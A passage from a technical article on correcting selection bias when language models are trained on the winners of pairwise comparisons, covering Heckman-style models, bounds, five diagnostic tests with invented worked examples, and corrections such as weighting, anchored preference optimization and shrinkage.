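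Mixing prompts causes a different error. Suppose a generator always answers half the prompts well and the other half badly. Half of the winners are bad, so taking the square root gives an estimate that 71% of all outputs are bad, although the true share is 50%. With several graded winners per prompt, the developer can apply the square root to each prompt separately. With only one, the true share lies between the share of winners that are bad and the square root of that share, as long as the judge is perfect. This is because the mean of F² over prompts can't exceed the mean of F or be less than the square of that mean.

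The problem is harder if several generators with different habits wrote the candidates and the file doesn't record which generator wrote the chosen one. *Linear Regression with Self-Selection Bias in Polynomial Time* (2026) studies a mathematical version in which the analyst sees only the largest of several outcomes and doesn't know which equation produced it. It gives an algorithm whose data and computing needs grow polynomially with the number of equations, while the needs of a 2023 algorithm grew exponentially. The result is about linear equations, and nobody has shown that it applies to text quality.

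### Bounds instead of estimates

A developer who doesn't want to assume a perfect judge or a normal distribution can estimate a range instead of a single value. Charles Manski developed this approach starting around 1990. The developer fills in the missing outcomes with their worst possible values, then with their best, to get the two ends of the range.

In the running example, 19% of winners are good. The losers' grades are missing, so anywhere from none to all of them could be good. Since half of all outputs are losers, the share of good outputs overall is between 9.5% and 59.5%. That range is too wide to be very useful, but calculating it requires no assumptions about the judge.

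The range narrows considerably under the mild assumption that better outputs are at least as likely to win as worse ones. Losers then can't be good more often than winners, so the upper limit falls to 19%. Unlike the square root, this range still contains the true value when the judge makes random mistakes.

| Method | Perfect judge | Judge right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Treat winners as typical outputs | 19% | 14.5% |
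| Square root | 10% | 7.5% |
| Bounds with no assumption | 9.5–59.5% | 7.3–57.3% |
| Bounds if losers are no better than winners | 9.5–19% | 7.3–14.5% |
| True share of good outputs | 10% | 10% |

David Lee's bounds, published in 2009, are used to estimate causal effects. Suppose a developer adds a system prompt to a random half of the generator's attempts and wants to know whether it improves the answers. Only winners have grades, and the system prompt raises the share of outputs that win from 50% to 60%. Comparing the winners' grades directly is biased, because the winners with the system prompt include outputs that would have lost without it.

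Those extra winners make up a sixth of the second group. Lee's method compares the two groups' averages twice, first without the highest-graded sixth of the second group and then without the lowest-graded sixth. If the original group averages 7.0 and the second group averages 6.8 after the first trim and 7.6 after the second, the effect is between −0.2 and +0.6 for outputs that would have won either way. The method requires random assignment and assumes that the system prompt never turns a win into a loss, but it doesn't require a normal distribution or an instrument. That assumption is doubtful for language models, since a request for more detail could easily help one answer and ruin another.

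### Estimating preferences from a sample of alternatives

Sometimes a developer only needs to know which outputs the judge would prefer, not how good they are. McFadden's 1978 result shows that estimating preferences doesn't require a record of every alternative. A household chooses a home from thousands, but the analyst can estimate its preferences from the home it chose and a small sample of the others.

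The result holds for logit models, which include the Bradley-Terry model. Let D be the small set of options that the analyst keeps. In the formula for the choice probability, the analyst adds a correction to the reward of each option y in D, equal to the logarithm of the probability of sampling D if y had been chosen. If that probability is the same for every option in D, the corrections cancel. For a chosen output a and one alternative b, this leaves the Bradley-Terry formula. Preference data needs no correction, because the judge actually chose from the pair. As long as the logit model holds, reward gaps estimated from pairs also predict what the judge would choose from a larger set.

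If the developer deletes the loser, D contains only a, and the formula becomes exp r(a)/exp r(a). This equals 1 for every possible reward, so the winner alone contains no information about the judge's preferences.

Keeping both the winning and losing texts makes estimation simple. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) show that if the reward is a weighted sum of features, estimating it amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the winner's features and the loser's. The pairs still aren't enough to estimate absolute quality, which Heckman's model can estimate only because it also uses grades.

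A logit model requires that the odds between two outputs don't depend on which other outputs are available. Real preferences can violate this, and can even be circular. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) uses econometric methods to relax the related assumption that a logistic curve turns reward gaps into probabilities. It addresses errors in the shape of that curve but doesn't address selection.

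### Applications to search rankings and language models

The closest full application of Heckman's model is to search engines. A search engine can learn from clicks, but users can click only on documents that the engine showed them. Ovaisi, Ahsan and colleagues (2020), in *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems*, first fit a probit to all the documents for a query, shown or not, to predict which ones the engine would show. They then use λ and the features of the shown documents to predict clicks. As with preference pairs, the method requires data that developers usually throw away, here the features of documents the engine didn't show.

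The method was tested on Yahoo search data in which experts had graded each document's relevance. The clicks came from simulated users who saw only the top 1 to 30 results. The rival method gave more weight to clicks on low-ranked results, which users are less likely to notice.

On the smaller of two datasets, the Heckman method did better than the rival method when a result's position had little effect on clicks and worse when the effect was severe. When the effect was moderate, each method did better on one of the two measures of ranking quality. The Heckman method was also much less sensitive to clicks on irrelevant documents. On the larger dataset, it placed relevant documents higher than the rival method did at every level of position effect tested.

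These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the correction worked for the reason Heckman gives. Ovaisi and colleagues used the same features in both equations, so they had no exclusion restriction. They could have used one, because whether a document makes the top ten depends on the other documents for that query, just as a win depends on the opponent. They also kept the λ term in the score used to rank documents, whereas Heckman's estimate for the whole population leaves it out. Some of the improvement may therefore come from λ acting as an extra feature.

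The nearest work on language models concerns thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) note that unhappy users respond more often than happy ones. In one deployment they cite, 34% of answers were satisfactory according to the raw ratings, compared with 83% according to a corrected estimate. They mention Heckman's model but use post-stratification, which estimates quality for each topic and weights each estimate by the topic's share of all conversations.

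The method was tested on simulated feedback from UltraFeedback, with GPT-4's scores treated as the truth. As the simulated selection became stronger, the raw average was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. A model given rough prior information about how often users give each kind of rating was off by 4 to 13 points. Without that information, every version was off by 22 to 33 points.

Without extra knowledge, counts of thumbs up and thumbs down can't establish how many answers were good. Suppose 1,000 conversations produce 20 thumbs up and 30 thumbs down. Half the answers could be good, with 4% of satisfied users and 6% of dissatisfied users responding. Or 80% could be good, with response rates of 2.5% and 15%. Both explanations fit the counts exactly, so more conversations wouldn't help to choose between them. In Heckman's model, a good instrument supplies the missing information.

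*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) lists bounds and explicit models of missing data as research opportunities for preference learning. It also cites work that uses instruments to remove confounding during alignment, which is a different problem from the bias caused by selecting outputs that won a comparison.

No published study appears to have fitted a Heckman-type model to preference pairs from language models. Using winning as the selection equation and the opponent as the exclusion restriction is therefore a derivation that remains untested on such data. A test would need randomly paired outputs, the losers' texts, and grades from raters who saw one output at a time. If the raters also graded the losers, the developer could fit the model without those grades and check whether it recovers the generator's true average.

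## How to test a set of winners for selection bias

A developer can use five tests to check a set of winners for selection bias. Each test needs something that a file of winners doesn't provide, such as the losing outputs, expert answers or access to the generator.

| Test | What it detects | Published runs on real data |
|---|---|---|
| Grade winners, losers and expert answers on a fixed scale | Winners too poor to imitate | Yes, but without expert answers |
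| Score the winners again with a fresh judge | The winner's curse | In part: agreement on the order of pairs, not the size of the drop |
| Count traits in generator outputs, winners and human text | Inherited and amplified habits | In part: two columns at a time, or a related set of three |
| Regress winners' grades on their opponents' strength | Whether winning depends on quality | None found, so this is a proposal |
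| Train a control student on random outputs | Gains that selection did not cause | In part: the comparison with theory, without the control |

An invented dataset of 1,000 prompts illustrates the first two tests. One generator wrote two answers to each prompt. An AI judge scored every answer from 1 to 10, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair won. An expert also answered every prompt.

### Grade answers on a fixed scale

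The developer draws a random sample of prompts, mixes the winners, losers and expert answers together, and removes anything that shows which is which. Raters who took no part in the selection then grade one answer at a time against a written standard. The developer sets the pass mark before seeing any grades, then reports the pass rate of each group and the share of winner-loser pairs in which both answers fail.

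Suppose the pass mark for the invented dataset is 7 out of 10.

| | Average grade | Pass rate | Standard error of pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert answers | 8.0 | 89% | 1.0 points |
| Winners | 6.0 | 40% | 1.5 points |
| Losers | 5.0 | 23% | 1.3 points |

The pairs divide as follows.

| | Loser passes | Loser fails |
|---|---|---|
| Winner passes | 150 | 250 |
| Winner fails | 80 | 520 |

Both answers fail in 520 pairs (52%, with a standard error of 1.6 points), and a better judge could not have picked a passing winner in any of them. In the 330 pairs with exactly one passing answer, the judge picked it 76% of the time and picked the failing answer in the other 80 pairs. Most of the 600 failing winners therefore come from the generator's low quality, and judging errors account for at most 80.

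The average gap between an expert's answer and the winner is 2.0 points. If the gap has a standard deviation of 2.1 across prompts, its standard error is 0.07. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ at the 5% significance level, a developer needs about

n = 7.85 × (standard deviation / δ)²

prompts. A gap of 0.3 points would take 385. Shares need more data: telling a dataset in which both answers fail 52% of the time from one in which they fail 47% of the time would take about 1,570 pairs from each.

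*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024), the most thorough published audit of this kind, labelled about 4,200 responses from the red-teaming half of HH-RLHF that crowdworkers had preferred as less harmful. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed, for example by repeating the question or writing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful. If the crowdworkers were right that the alternatives were worse, both responses in those pairs were harmful.

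When the auditors labelled 400 responses a second time, agreement was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), but the totals for each category hardly changed. The share of responses in each category can therefore be useful even when individual labels are unreliable.

They also trained small models on the dataset, using SFT on the preferred responses and then DPO. In one printed example, a model trained on both halves was asked how to terminate a contract and replied that it didn't understand the question. A model trained only on the helpfulness half tried to answer. One example is weak evidence, but the reply closely resembles the failures among the winners.

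The same audit found that 45% of the preferred answers in BeaverTails, a dataset with separate safety labels, were harmful. In a small set of harmlessness examples from the benchmark BIG-bench, 12% were harmful and 62% were acceptable.

Raters should not know which answer won. *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo review 2,000 samples from Anthropic's dataset. The model often rated the preferred response as dishonest or potentially harmful, but it disputed the order of only 18 pairs, or 0.9%. That rate seems too low, given that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed only 63% of the time. The prompt told GPT-4 Turbo which response had been chosen, which may have made it less likely to disagree.

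In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons in which clinicians chose between two anonymous answers and rated both from −2 to +2. On the safety criteria, the preferred answer was rated no higher than the rejected one in 39–46% of votes. Some of those votes were ties, which are likely on a five-point scale. The same clinician gave both the ratings and the preference, so one might have expected them to agree more than they would with independent raters.

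Developers may also remove the worst pairs from a dataset before publishing it. Annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) could mark that neither response was valid, and the developers removed every sample with even one such mark. Grading the released pairs would therefore underestimate how often both responses had failed.

Raters' standards also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, including only pairs of models that had not changed. Users voted that both answers were bad 17.1% of the time on average, and for the same pair of models that share rose by 1.71 points a month. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. A developer should therefore have all three groups graded in the same period. To compare the results with an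 older audit, the raters can regrade some of its answers. Chen and colleagues used votes on other unchanged models to correct for the drift, which cut the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

Individual raters are inconsistent even over short periods. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the median annotator in PRISM, a dataset of human ratings, gave scores at least 15 points apart to more than half of the similar-prompt pairs they rated. Random errors largely average out in a mean grade, but they can bias a pass rate if many answers are close to the pass mark.

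Low grades are a warning for DPO as well as for SFT. *AIR* (2025) compared preference pairs with similar gaps between winner and loser, and found that DPO did 9.35 points better overall when the winner had scored at least 8 than when it had scored 6 or less.

### Score the winners again

To measure the winner's curse, the developer needs the original scores and new scores from a judge that took no part in the selection. The new judge should score the losers as well as the winners, because a stricter judge would lower the winners' scores even if there were no curse. For each judge, the developer subtracts the average score of all answers from the average score of the winners. The curse is measured by how much smaller this lead is under the new judge.

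In the invented dataset, the human grades from the previous test give a third set of scores.

| Scored by | Winners | Losers | All answers | Winners' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge that selected them | 6.50 | 4.50 | 5.50 | 1.00 |
| A fresh AI judge | 5.85 | 4.55 | 5.20 | 0.65 |
| Human raters | 6.00 | 5.00 | 5.50 | 0.50 |

The winners' average falls by 0.65 under the fresh judge, but the judge's strictness accounts for 0.30 of that, so their lead falls by 0.35. If the change in lead has a standard deviation of 1.2 across pairs, the standard error is 0.04. Detecting a drop of 0.35 takes about 93 pairs, and detecting a drop of 0.1 takes about 1,130.

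The human raters put the lead lower still, at 0.50. If their errors are unrelated to those of the AI judges and all three use the scale in the same way, half of the original lead is real quality and another 0.15 comes from errors that the two AI judges share, such as overrating long answers. Without the human grades, a developer would count that 0.15 as quality.

The remaining 0.35 may reflect consistent preferences that only the first judge has, as well as luck. If the first judge's scores vary from run to run, having it score everything again can help separate its preferences from luck, because its random errors will mostly disappear while its preferences remain.

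The choice of fresh judge therefore matters, because judges can share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs with trusted labels. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between the errors of strong judges like these and those of small open-weight ones was 0.07.

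A small model may thus be a more independent check on a strong judge, but the small models in that study were right only about 66% of the time. A judge that can barely tell good outputs from bad ones will also give the winners a smaller lead, which a developer could mistake for the winner's curse. To guard against this mistake, the developer can test the fresh judge on some pairs with a known difference in quality.

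Adding judges helps less than it seems to. Hossain and colleagues estimate that their main panel of ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of their comparisons, counting every vote separately gave a statistically significant result, while treating each pair as one observation did not. A developer with several fresh judges should average their scores for each pair before calculating a standard error.

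If the original judge gave only verdicts, the developer can count how often a fresh judge prefers the same answer. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, did this for five public preference datasets, using a separate reward model as the fresh judge. In four of the datasets, including UltraFeedback, the reward model agreed with the recorded order in only 70–80% of pairs. Agreement was higher on the fifth, a dataset of code, where errors may be easier to spot. Under the earlier formula for judges who agree, 70–80% implies a reliability of roughly 0.6 to 0.8, so 20% to 40% of the winners' lead would be luck. The formula's assumptions make this a rough guide at best.

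Disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong, but reading the pair sometimes does. Mauck and Mueller (2023), in *Use Cleanlab to Improve LLMs*, found a pair in HH-RLHF in which the rejected response explained how to make a piñata, as the user had asked, while the preferred one only described what a piñata is. Their article promotes a commercial tool for finding such errors and gives no error rate.

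Hu and Tang applied the same principle to instructions by scoring them on unused items. They also found inflated validation scores in two published prompt optimisers, GEPA and MIPROv2. With 16 validation items, the overstatement reached 26 points for GEPA and 7 points for MIPROv2.

### Count traits in three kinds of text

The developer lists traits such as length, bulleted lists, particular words and opening compliments, then measures them in the generator's outputs, the winners and human answers to the same prompts. Comparing the generator's outputs with the winners shows what selection changed, while comparing them with the human answers can reveal habits that selection could not remove.

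If the developer has every pair, the winners and losers together are the generator's outputs. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the winner has the trait, and c the number in which only the loser has it. Among n pairs, selection changed the trait's frequency by

(b − c) / 2n,

and (b − c)/√(b + c) is approximately a z-score. For the bulleted lists in the earlier example, 1,000 pairs would give about b = 300 and c = 200. That is a rise of 5 points with a z-score of 4.5.

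In that example, b = c = 0 for opening compliments, so comparing the pairs alone does not reveal the problem. If human writers open 3% of their answers with a compliment, the problem is obvious from the third column.

Bharadwaj and colleagues counted how often five traits occurred in the winner, the loser or both in 2,500 Skywork pairs, but they didn't include human text for comparison. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, did include human text, but compared it with the outputs of two models instead of with winners and losers. They gave the first halves of 9,853 scientific abstracts to a base Llama model with 3 billion parameters and to the version that Meta had trained to follow instructions, then compared both models' continuations with the real second halves. The abstracts dated from 2020, so they were unlikely to have been written with help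 from a chatbot.

The instruction-following model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of those significantly more often than the human authors did. The adjective "nuanced" went from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words.

Juzek and Ward tested whether people's preferences could explain why words such as "nuanced" became more common. They paired abstracts containing different numbers of these words, and participants chose the one with more of them 52.4% of the time, a real but slight preference. One round of selecting the winners of pairs can at most double a word's frequency, so it could not by itself have made "nuanced" more than 80 times as common. Repeated rounds, DPO or other training data must have contributed.

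Testing a long list of traits will produce false alarms. If selection had no effect on any of 800 words, about 40 would still appear significant at the 5% level. The list of overused words includes "radar", but Juzek and Ward doubt that human feedback promoted it. The test also can't show whether a difference from human writing is bad, and it will miss any trait that nobody counted.

### Regress winners' grades on their opponents

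If the developer assigns opponents at random and winning depends on quality, the selection model predicts higher grades for the winners that beat stronger opponents.

The developer draws an opponent at random for each comparison from several models or outputs, and raters who can't see the opponent grade the winner. The opponent's strength should come from its own grade or its record in other comparisons. The developer then regresses winners' grades on opponents' strength and uses the slope as the test statistic. The developer should either compare only outputs for the same prompt or draw opponents from the same list for every prompt.

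In the earlier example with two opponents graded 3 and 7, the winners averaged 5.58 and 8.05. Regressing the winners' grades on their opponents' grades gives a slope of (8.05 − 5.58)/4, or about 0.62 points for each point of the opponent's grade. If raters also grade the losers, the same regression on all outputs should give a slope of zero. A nonzero slope suggests that opponents weren't assigned randomly or that the raters' grades depended on the opponent.

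A flat slope among winners is harder to interpret. The opponents may have been too similar, or the generator's outputs may all be about equally good. If stronger opponents clearly won more often and the generator's outputs varied in quality, a flat slope suggests the judge and the raters value different things, although errors in measuring the opponents' strength also flatten the slope. A steep slope doesn't mean the winners are good enough to imitate, because the slope measures only how winning depends on quality.

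### Train a control student

The last test measures the effect on a trained model. The developer trains one student on the winners and a control student on randomly chosen outputs of the same generator. Both students use the same prompts, number of examples and training settings, preferably with several random seeds. A judge compares each student's answers with fresh answers from the generator. If the students started as copies of the generator, the results are fairly easy to interpret.

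| Student trained on winners | Control student | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near the predicted win rate | Near 50% | Selection had the expected effect |
| Below the predicted win rate | Below 50% | Fine-tuning itself did some damage |
| Above 50% | Equally far above 50% | The gain didn't come from the judge's choices |

If the student is a different model from the generator, the control shows how much the student gained or lost just by imitating the generator, and the difference between the two students shows the effect of selection.

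The predicted win rate is 0.5 plus twice the variance of average preference (Zhang and Ranganath, Theorem 5.1). Noise in the preference estimates inflates a variance computed directly from them. If the developer in the running example estimated each output's average preference from four comparisons, the formula would predict a win rate of 72.6%, which is above the two-thirds ceiling, instead of 63.5%.

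The developer can avoid this inflation by drawing three outputs for each prompt and having the judge compare the first with each of the other two. The chance that the first beats both is the mean of the squared average preference, so doubling the share of prompts on which this happens gives the predicted win rate. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error in the running example is about 2.9 points.

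Comparing the two students' answers with each other takes fewer prompts than comparing each student with the generator. A perfect control student reproduces the generator, so the predicted win rate is still 63.5%. About 105 prompts would distinguish that from 50%, compared with about 210 for each student in separate comparisons with the generator. Those figures don't include differences between training runs, which the developer can measure only by training with more seeds. Both students should also sample at the generator's temperature, because a lower temperature can change the win rate by itself.

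Zhang and Ranganath compared observed win rates with predicted ones but did not train a control model on random outputs. The closest thing to such a control is the Delta Learning experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got slightly worse after SFT on its own answers. Landesberg used random choice as a baseline for best-of-n but did not train a student on the results.

A win rate can match the prediction even when the judge is biased. Zhang and Ranganath used the same model to relabel the preference data and to evaluate the trained students. This suited their goal of checking the theory, but if that model rated answers higher for being long, both the predicted and the observed gains would include the effect of length. A developer who wants to know whether the answers improved needs a different judge for the final comparison, ideally people.

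## How to correct for the selection

A correction changes the distribution of text the student learns to imitate, so the developer must first decide what that distribution should be. The winners in the running example are 19% good, 65% middling and 16% bad. This mix has too few bad answers for a student meant to match the generator and too many for one meant to match an expert.

### Choosing a target

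If output y makes up a share q(y) of the winners and the developer wants it to make up a share t(y), each winner should get the weight

t(y) / q(y).

In SFT, the weight multiplies that example's loss. To undo the selection, the developer sets t equal to g, the generator's own distribution. Zhang and Ranganath show that q(y) is proportional to g(y) times the average preference a(y), so the weight is proportional to 1/a(y). Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting.

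Dividing the winners' shares by 0.95, 0.65 and 0.20 gives 0.2, 1.0 and 0.8. Rescaled to sum to 1, these are 10%, 50% and 40%, which are the generator's original shares, not the expert's. A student trained with these weights would win 50% of its comparisons with the generator, so the judging would have brought no improvement. The weights are more useful for estimating a generator's average quality from graded winners, as an alternative to Heckman's estimator.

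The same winners can be weighted toward other targets.

| Target | Weight on good | Weight on middling | Weight on bad | Win rate against the generator | Value of 1,000 winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The generator | 0.53 | 0.77 | 2.50 | 50% | 696 |
| The winners as they are | 1 | 1 | 1 | 63.5% | 1,000 |
| Best of four | 1.81 | 0.97 | 0.16 | 74.2% | 808 |
| Good answers only | 5.26 | 0 | 0 | 95% | 190 |
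| The expert | – | – | – | – | 0 |

The last column is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is an example's weight. It is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an average about as precise. Unequal weights lower it because a few examples then count for most of the total. The expert's row is empty because there are no such winners to weight.

These figures come from the formula, not from an experiment, and real text is harder to weight. The developer needs each winner's average preference, a, which takes several more comparisons per prompt to estimate. Weighting can also give a few examples very large weights. If quality varies continuously and the judge is perfect, the variance of 1/a among the winners is infinite. Capping the weights keeps the variance finite but leaves some of the selection bias in place. A developer who still has the losers can avoid weighting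 by using them along with the winners, since together they are already a sample from the generator.

### Pass marks and human demonstrations

When winners are too poor to imitate, the simplest correction is to keep only those that reach a minimum score on a fixed scale, as in FeedME. In the invented dataset of 1,000 prompts, a minimum score of 7 would keep 400 winners.

Fan, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Preference-Oriented Supervised Fine-Tuning*, give some evidence that discarding data can help. They sorted OpenHermes, a public set of 240,000 instructions and answers, by the probability three existing chat models assigned to each answer. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters did best after plain SFT on the top 40%, rather than on the full set. Three filters from earlier work helped more, raising its average on six benchmarks from 61.9 to between 64.0 and 64.7. The answers in OpenHermes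 were not chosen through comparisons, so the best cut-off for a set of preferred answers could be quite different.

A pass mark can only choose among answers the generator has written. Mixing in human demonstrations adds new ones. If a share m of the training examples comes from experts, the student's target is

m × (experts' distribution) + (1 − m) × (winners' distribution).

With m = 0.2 in the running example, the student would write the expert's answer a fifth of the time, and its win rate against the generator would rise from 63.5% to 70.8%. To match the 84.5% that best-of-ten selection reaches, 58% of the examples would have to come from experts. So with a small number of expert demonstrations, the student can give the missing answer but usually doesn't.

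### Anchored preference optimization

The developer can also keep the loser and train on the contrast between it and the winner, as in DPO. The Delta Learning experiments showed that this can work even when the winners are worse than the student's own outputs. But DPO's loss falls whenever the winner's probability rises relative to the loser's, even if both probabilities go up or both go down.

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, argue that the developer should choose among these outcomes. If the student usually writes answers worth 9 out of 10 and the winner is worth 8, raising the winner's probability may do harm. Anchored preference optimization (APO) therefore has two versions. Let r(y) = β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)], which is positive if training has made y more probable. The losses for a winner w and a loser l are

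APO-zero: −σ(r(w)) + σ(r(l))

APO-down: σ(r(w)) − σ(r(w) − r(l)).

APO-zero raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, so it suits winners that are better than the student's own outputs. When the winners are worse, APO-down is a better fit because it lowers both probabilities, the loser's by more. The push on each term also fades once the term has moved far from its starting value.

They tested both on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with four datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts. The table shows the average change in percentage points over 18 checkpoints on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of hard questions with known answers, with the June 2024 edition before the slash and the August 2024 edition after it. The student started at about 41% on both editions.

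| Winner and loser | SFT on winners | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from other models, mostly weaker than the student | −1.6 / +0.4 | −0.7 / +2.9 | −2.0 / +1.3 | +0.6 / +3.5 |
| Two answers by the student, ranked by GPT-4 Turbo | −0.9 / +2.6 | +0.6 / +2.7 | 0.0 / +2.2 | +1.6 / +3.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision of the student's answer, over the original | −0.9 / +0.9 | −1.7 / +2.8 | +2.9 / +4.4 | −5.2 / −3.6 |
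| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer, over the student's | +0.5 / +2.7 | −6.9 / −4.4 | −2.7 / −12.0 | −12.5 / +0.2 |

APO-down did best when the winners were mostly weaker than the student, and APO-zero did best on the revisions, as the theory predicts. In theory, APO-zero should also do best on the student's own winning answers, since these should be slightly better than its average answer. The evidence for this is mixed, because APO-zero had the best single checkpoint but APO-down had the better average. Choosing the wrong version can leave the student worse than before training, as APO-down did by several points on the revisions.

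SFT did best in the bottom row, where the winners came from a much stronger model. This fits the earlier finding that imitation works when the winners are good enough. (The June results for SFT are identical in the second and third rows, down to the standard deviation, so one of them may be a copying error.)

The developer has to know whether the winners are better than the student before choosing a version, and a preference dataset doesn't contain that information. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest using a reward model to choose the version separately for each pair. But the scores from a reward model trained on comparisons include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, so the developer would also have to score the student's own answers to the same prompt.

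### Weighting by other models' likelihoods

Preference-oriented supervised fine-tuning (PoFT), the method that Fan and colleagues propose, needs no loser. It compares models instead of answers. For each training example, it computes the average log-probability per token under the student and under several models that developers have already trained to follow instructions. The loss is

−log σ(student's average − other models' average).

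The gradient is the ordinary SFT gradient multiplied by

τ = P / (P + p),

where p is the student's typical probability per token and P is the other models'. Suppose p is 0.3. An answer with P = 0.5 gets a weight of 0.63, and one with P = 0.1 gets 0.25. PoFT thus works like a soft pass mark, reducing the influence of answers that the other models find improbable without discarding them.

Across two base models and three datasets, PoFT raised the benchmark average by 0.19 to 2.17 points over plain SFT. It helped most on OpenHermes, where the other models' probabilities varied most. Its lead grew when Fan and colleagues added 50,000 deliberately corrupted examples. But plain SFT after any of the three filters scored higher than PoFT did on the unfiltered data (63.5), so discarding bad examples gives much of the benefit. Combining PoFT with a filter added about 0.2 points more.

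PoFT requires running each example through three more models. A greater concern when the examples are preferred outputs is that the probability these models assign to an answer reflects its familiarity as well as its quality. PoFT would give an excellent answer in an unusual style less weight than a dull answer full of stock phrases. It could therefore reduce the number of bad demonstrations while making the student sound more like other chat models.

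### Correcting for inherited traits

If all the candidates come from one generator that opens every answer with a compliment, every winner will open with one too. If four generators win equally often and only one has this habit, about 25% of winners will open with a compliment. Using several generators also makes the outputs more varied, which Zhang and Ranganath recommend because it gives the judge more to choose between.

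The generators rarely win equally often, though, so the strongest one's habits are overrepresented among the winners. In the earlier example, 68% of the winners had headings, although only half of the candidates did and headings didn't affect the judge's choices. The developer could compare outputs only with others from the same generator and keep the same number of winners from each generator. That brings headings back to 50%, but the student no longer benefits from the judge's preference for the more accurate generator.

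Matching controls a single trait directly. The developer compares answers that contain lists only to other answers that contain lists, so lists can't affect which answer wins. This removes the judge's influence on the trait but not the generator's. In the earlier example, the student's use of lists rose by 35 points, and matching would have prevented only 5 of those points.

Matching can also distort the frequency it is meant to protect. If a share p of outputs has the trait and the developer keeps every pair that happens to match, the share of winners with the trait is

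p² / [p² + (1 − p)²].

If the developer keeps only pairs in which both outputs have a trait or both lack it, a trait found in 50% of outputs stays at 50%, but one found in 20% falls to 6%, because two outputs with a rare trait are rarely paired. To avoid this, the developer has to keep the two kinds of pair in the trait's original proportions, which for the 20% trait means one pair with it for every four without.

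The revisions in the APO experiment are a stricter form of matching. GPT-4 Turbo improved the student's answer while changing as little as possible, so most differences between winner and loser were improvements. The two texts shared 43% of their distinct tokens on average, compared with 24% when GPT-4 Turbo wrote its own answer. With APO-zero, the August score rose by 4.4 points on the revisions and fell by 12.0 on the independent answers, even though GPT-4 Turbo wrote both sets of winners. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain that contrastive training uses any difference between the two texts, relevant or not. SFT did better on the independent answers. It never uses the loser, so it can't benefit from a close match between the two.

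For SFT, it makes more sense to weight the winners to match a reference frequency, such as how often human writers use lists for similar prompts. If 55% of winners have lists and the reference is 20%, winners with lists get a weight of 0.20/0.55 = 0.36 and the others get 0.80/0.45 = 1.78. This reduces the effective sample size of 1,000 winners to 669. The reduction grows steeply as a trait becomes universal. If 97% of winners open with a compliment and the reference is 3%, the effective sample size is only 32. If all of them do, weighting can't correct for the trait because there are no examples without it to weight up.

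The developer also needs a separate reference for each kind of prompt, because recipes should have more lists than letters of condolence.

### Correcting the estimate of how good the winners are

For the winner's curse, the developer needs one remedy for the inflated scores and another for the choice of winner.

The developer can get an estimate without selection bias by selecting with one judge and grading with another, but the selection is then less accurate than if both judges were used to select. If two judges are equally reliable and have independent errors, the average of their scores has reliability 2h/(1 + h), where h is the reliability of one judge. For h = 0.5, the average has reliability 0.67, and selecting with one judge instead of both reduces the winners' true advantage by 13%.

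In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) simulated a job-training programme with 13 sites. Choosing the best site with half the data and estimating its effect with the other half removed the winner's curse, but the chosen site's true effect was on average over 25% smaller than when all the data were used to choose. A developer can limit this kind of loss by selecting outputs with all the regular judges and scoring the selected outputs with a fresh judge only on a random sample of prompts.

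Shrinkage corrects the scores without a second judge. It replaces a score s with the expected quality from the earlier formula, m + h(s − m), where m is the generator's average score for that prompt. This changes which winners reach a fixed pass mark. If the average for a prompt is 5, the winner scored 8 and h is 0.5, the shrunk score is 6.5. The winner therefore fails a pass mark of 7, which would have required an original score of 9.

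Shrinkage is a simple Bayesian estimate that depends on the assumed spread of true quality. *Overcoming the winner's curse (2024)*, an Amazon paper on product experiments, shows that Bayesian estimates avoid overstating the impact of launched features if the prior beliefs are right. Wrong prior beliefs can make Bayesian intervals unreliable. Andrews and colleagues ran simulations based on estimates of economic mobility in American neighbourhoods, using the common assumption that true effects follow a normal distribution. The resulting intervals contained the truth between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the city.

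### Inference on winners

Andrews and colleagues developed corrections that don't require a prior. An option wins only if its estimate is higher than the runner-up's, so the winner's estimate follows a normal distribution cut off below the runner-up's estimate. The conditional correction is the true value at which the observed estimate would be the median of that truncated distribution.

Suppose a developer tests two checkpoints of a student model, and each measured gain has a standard error of 1 point. If the better checkpoint gained 3 points, the correction to that figure depends on how close the other checkpoint's gain was to 3.

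| Runner-up's measured gain | Corrected gain of the winner |
|---|---|
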